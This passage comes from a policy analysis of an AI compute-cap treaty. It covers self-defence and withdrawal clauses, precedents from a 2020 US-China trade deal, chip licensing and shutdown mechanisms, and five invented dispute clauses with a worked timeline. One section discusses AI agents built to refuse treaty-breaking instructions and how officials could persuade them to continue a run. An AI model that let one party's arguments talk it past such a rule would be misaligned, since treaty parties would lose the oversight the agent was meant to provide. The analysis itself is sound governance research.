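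The drafters argue that self-defence may require action before superintelligence exists, because waiting could be fatal. They also think an open threat deters better than an unspoken one, and that sufficiently frightened states will act regardless of the treaty. A written clause can at least forbid them to use the danger as an excuse for conquest. As precedents, the drafters cite the Stuxnet sabotage of Iranian centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

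Those episodes show that states use force against dangerous programmes, but they don't show that the law permits it. The United Nations Charter bans force between states unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is acting in self-defence, which the Charter allows "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments also accept defence against an imminent attack. In 1981, however, the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor that Israel feared would produce nuclear weapons.

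Training an AI model is even harder to describe as an imminent attack. The drafters say that nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, so they set a cautious limit. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times that limit. Yet in their definitions they presume that any unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence. Under such a rule, A could treat B's run at 1.5 times the cap as grounds for a strike without any evidence about the resulting model.

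Consent is a better legal argument than self-defence. A state may agree to foreign military action on its territory, and parties to this treaty would have agreed in advance. But a government about to be attacked will probably withdraw its consent, and the draft also allows action against states that never signed. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart, is void as a whole, even if only one clause conflicts. Many lawyers consider the ban on force to be such a norm. A state in breach could therefore argue that the enforcement clause voids the whole treaty and that the compute cap never bound it.

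The clause would be most dangerous when both sides are in breach, because nothing in Article XII requires the acting state to have complied with the treaty. The United States and China could each hold credible evidence against the other, and each could deny that the other's strike was proportionate. The ban on retaliation would then fail, and either state could block the Council's review. It would be better for a compute treaty to authorise only measures short of force. The parties would keep whatever right of self-defence the UN Charter gives them.

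### Leaving during a dispute

Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The 2023 draft has such a clause and requires six months' notice, while MIRI's requires twelve. Finke recommends four months, based on the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far. A signatory that gave notice when it saw an outsider start building one would then be free of the limit by the time the data centre was finished. About 28 percent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods.

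None of these texts includes a rule on whether a party may leave over a crisis it helped cause. In the worked case, A could cite B's run as its extraordinary event, and B could cite A's refusals. The US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in much this way. In February 2019 the United States accused Russia of having a banned missile and gave six months' notice, Russia made accusations of its own, and both suspended the treaty. Neither needed a judgment on the other's complaint, because the exit clause let each party decide whether its supreme interests were in danger.

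Finke gives North Korea as an example of a withdrawal that other parties reject, but leaves aside how to handle such cases. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In 2003 it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. Many states still do not accept that it left. An AI treaty could avoid this argument by providing that a suspended notice lapses and that a new notice starts the full period again.

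Finke also assumes that no party can shut down another's chips, so states comply mainly to protect their reputations. That incentive weakens once both have broken the agreement, since each can tell other governments that it was only responding to the other. Finke's recommended agreement would end after five years unless the parties accepted conditions for relaxing it or extended it for two more. Two governments in a dispute near that date could wait for the agreement to expire.

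Leaving would be much harder under the MIRI draft. During the twelve months, a departing state would have to hand over or disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. It would still be subject to protective actions afterwards. These terms stop a state from leaving in order to race, but they make cheating in secret easier than leaving openly. If the United States and China both gave notice, each would have to give up this hardware under the supervision of a rival it had just accused of cheating.

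A narrower restriction on withdrawal might work better. Finke's survey includes the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, under which a state involved in an armed conflict when its withdrawal notice expires stays bound until the conflict ends. A compute treaty could keep a state bound until it had repaired its own breach. The delay would need a limit, or a rival could trap a state in the treaty by refusing to accept that the repair was complete.

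### The 2020 trade agreement

The agreement that paused the tariff war between the United States and China in January 2020 had no outside judge. Under Article 7.4, a complaint went from designated officials to their deputy ministers, and then to the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier. If they could not agree on a remedy, the complaining side could suspend one of its own obligations under the agreement or take another proportionate measure.

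The other side could not retaliate against that measure or otherwise challenge it if it believed the measure was taken in good faith. If it saw bad faith, its remedy was to withdraw from the agreement. A government therefore had to accept a mildly excessive measure or end the whole deal, which discouraged tit-for-tat over small grievances.

This design has two weaknesses when both sides are in breach. The target decides whether the measure was taken in good faith, so it can escape the bar by alleging bad faith. And although both governments could file complaints, nothing required them to settle them together. Withdrawal would also be worse for a compute cap than for a trade deal, because other rules would still govern trade but none would replace the cap.

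Each government eventually accused the other of breaching the agreement. China bought less than 60 percent of the American exports it had promised to buy in 2020 and 2021, according to the economist Chad Bown. In April 2025 the Chinese government published a paper claiming that it had honoured the agreement and that the United States had not. That October the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into China's compliance under American trade law. Neither government is known to have used Article 7.4 to suspend an obligation, or to have withdrawn from the agreement. The clause seems to have failed mainly because both governments preferred other tools. An AI treaty would have to exclude such tools explicitly.

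Trade could also serve as pressure to reach an agreement. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to obtain a mutual one. Restricting chips would usually be retorsion until the United States promised them by treaty, as A did. This pressure works in only one direction because the United States controls far more of the chip supply, so if the United States were also in breach, China would have good reason to demand some equivalent pressure of its own.

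### Enforcement built into chips and AI agents

A treaty could rely less on retaliation if hardware prevented violations. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) compare this to an employer withholding income tax from wages, so that the government does not have to recover it later. Their proposals include chips with built-in limits on computation, automatic shutdown of large clusters, and offline licensing, which makes a chip stop working unless its owner obtains a new authorisation. They acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready for use.

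Suppose that each of B's 100,000 chips needed a new licence every 30 days. At 40 percent utilisation, B could compute this much on one set of licences:

100,000 x 10^15 x 0.4 x 2.59 x 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.04 x 10^26 FLOP

That is about a tenth of the cap, so B could exceed the cap by at most about 10 percent if A stopped renewing the licences as soon as B's run passed 10^27 FLOP. The April run exceeded it by 50 percent.

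The same power would let A stop B's chips over a mistaken accusation. B could then stop A's, and within a month hospitals and banks in both countries might lose the AI services they depend on. The MIRI draft mentions a harsher option, in which each side could permanently disable the other's clusters. This would be a poor response to a disputed breach because nobody could reverse it. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether such mechanisms are technically feasible, not the institutions that would resolve disputes.

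A third keyholder would reduce the danger. A, B and a neutral body could each hold a key, and a chip would keep running as long as any two of them approved. A could then stop B's chips only if the neutral body also withheld approval. When both governments had broken the treaty, the neutral body would have the deciding vote in each case. The system would still depend on chips that a government could not tamper with, and it would not cover chips made before the treaty.

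Software could also enforce some of the rules. *Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states use AI agents that refuse instructions that would break a chosen treaty. An agent helping to run B's data centre could refuse to continue a run past 10^27 FLOP. Mutual breach would make the agent's task much harder, because B's officials could tell it that A had broken the treaty first and that the run was a lawful countermeasure. The agent would then have to judge a legal argument using facts supplied by one party. It would be safer to instruct the agent to treat the cap as binding until a neutral body says otherwise. B would have to prove to A that its agents followed that instruction and that its engineers could not switch to other software.

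### Five clauses for A and B

The clauses below are invented for the worked case. They would replace both ordinary countermeasures and the right to end the treaty over a breach.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Neutral fact-finding | A standing panel of three decides whether a state broke the treaty, within 20 days for a test visit and 45 days for a training run. Each state reports any run that passes half the cap and keeps its operating records. |
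| Schedule of responses | A state may refuse one visit for each visit wrongly refused. A may delay 8,000 chips by up to a year for each 10^26 FLOP above the cap. B may defer one of A's visits for every 25,000 chips wrongly withheld. Before the panel reports, a state may only postpone visits or delay a quarter of the chips. |
| No counter-response | A state may challenge a response before the panel but may not retaliate against it. |
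| Continuing duties | The cap, confidentiality and cooperation with the panel continue throughout a dispute. Withdrawal takes six months, or up to eighteen if the leaving state has an unrepaired breach. |
| Joint remedy | If the panel finds that both states are in breach, they have 60 days to agree on a remedy. If they fail, the panel's own plan takes effect. |

Each state would choose one member of the panel, and those two would choose the chair before the treaty took effect. If a seat fell empty, the president of the International Court of Justice would be asked to fill it within ten days, so that neither state could stop the panel by recalling its member. The panel would still depend on evidence held by the accused state. The treaty could let the panel draw conclusions from missing records, but a state might have lost them for innocent reasons. A state that cited a leak or another excuse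 for not meeting its obligations would have to meet them if the evidence remained inconclusive.

The schedule bases its figures on the computation that the chips could perform. At 40 percent utilisation, 8,000 chips produce about 10^26 FLOP in a year. The rate for visits is a year's 100,000 chips divided by its four visits, which is arbitrary but easy to apply. Fixed responses are predictable, but they let a government decide that a breach is worth the consequences. B might gladly accept 40,000 late chips in return for an oversized model now. Doubling the response to a second breach within three years would make that less attractive. The figures would need regular revision, because 8,000 faster chips could perform more computation.

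The bar on counter-responses applies whatever the target thinks of the other side's motives, unlike the one in the 2020 trade agreement. The panel would decide whether a response stayed within the schedule. If it did not, the panel could order the responding state to reduce the response and make up for the excess. Until it ruled, the target would have to tolerate a response that might later prove unlawful. Governments facing an angry public may find that very hard, even for 20 days.

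Keeping the cap in force protects both states from the worst kind of reply, a second oversized model. But it also leaves a state that complies vulnerable if its rival races ahead. The clause therefore needs an exception that lets a state suspend the whole treaty immediately if the panel finds that the other has trained a model at more than three times the cap. That threshold is a guess, and a state that wanted to race could stay just below it.

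Under the last clause, delay leads to a settlement, whereas under the snapback arrangement for Iran it led to sanctions. If the two governments did nothing, the panel could impose terms like those in the settlement drafted for A and B. But a government that expected the panel's plan to favour it would have little reason to compromise before the deadline.

### From February to June under the clauses

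The table assumes that B announced its run on 30 April and that A complained the next day.

| Month | What happened | What the clauses would allow or require |
|---|---|---|
| February | A refuses two visits over an alleged leak | A may postpone the visits for up to 20 days while the panel investigates |
| April | B completes a run of 1.5 x 10^27 FLOP | B may refuse up to two visits if A wrongly refused two, but may not exceed the cap |
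| May | A stops all visits and chip licences | A may delay 10,000 chips at once and another 30,000 after a finding on 15 June, but must host visits |
| June | A gives ten days' notice of termination | The notice cannot take effect before December, and if both are in breach they have until 14 August to agree on a remedy |

The panel might have known about B's run before the quarrel started. On 100,000 chips at full speed, the run would have passed half the cap in early January, and B would have had to report it then. That report would settle whether B had started the run in response to A's refusals, but not whether B meant to stop at the cap, so the panel would have to keep watching the run.

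In February, A could have acted on its accusation without breaking the treaty. It would have postponed the visits, given the panel its evidence and had an answer by early March. B would have lost the two visits if the panel confirmed that its testers had broken their duty of confidentiality; otherwise, A would have had to host them. On the full-speed timetable, B's run was just passing the cap by then. B's government would have had either a finding in its favour or no grievance, and neither would have permitted it to continue the run.

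The April breach would still be serious, and the schedule would allow a severe response. For an excess of 5 x 10^26 FLOP, A could delay licences for 40,000 chips. A normally licenses about 8,300 a month, so 12,500 would fall due between the start of May and the middle of June. A could withhold 10,000 of these but would have to license the rest. After the panel's finding, A could stop all licences until early October, when it would reach the 40,000-chip limit. A's complete halt in May would therefore exceed the schedule by only 2,500 chips at first. B could not defer a visit over so few chips, which is a flaw caused by the schedule's large steps. A would breach the agreement much more clearly by cancelling the two remaining visits, because B had refused none of A's visits.

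If A had stopped everything anyway, the panel could find both states in breach on 15 June. The two states would then have 60 days to negotiate, and if they failed, the panel's plan would take effect on 14 August. A's notice of termination would not release it from the plan. But the panel could not make A's export office issue a licence, and A might ignore the plan.

A could make its promise more credible by storing 25,000 chips in a neutral country each January. That country would release them to B if the panel found that A had wrongly withheld licences. The chips would lose value in storage, and A might hesitate to send them abroad. B would need to offer something comparable, such as a cash deposit that it would forfeit if it exceeded the cap again. Neither deposit would remove a model that B had already trained.
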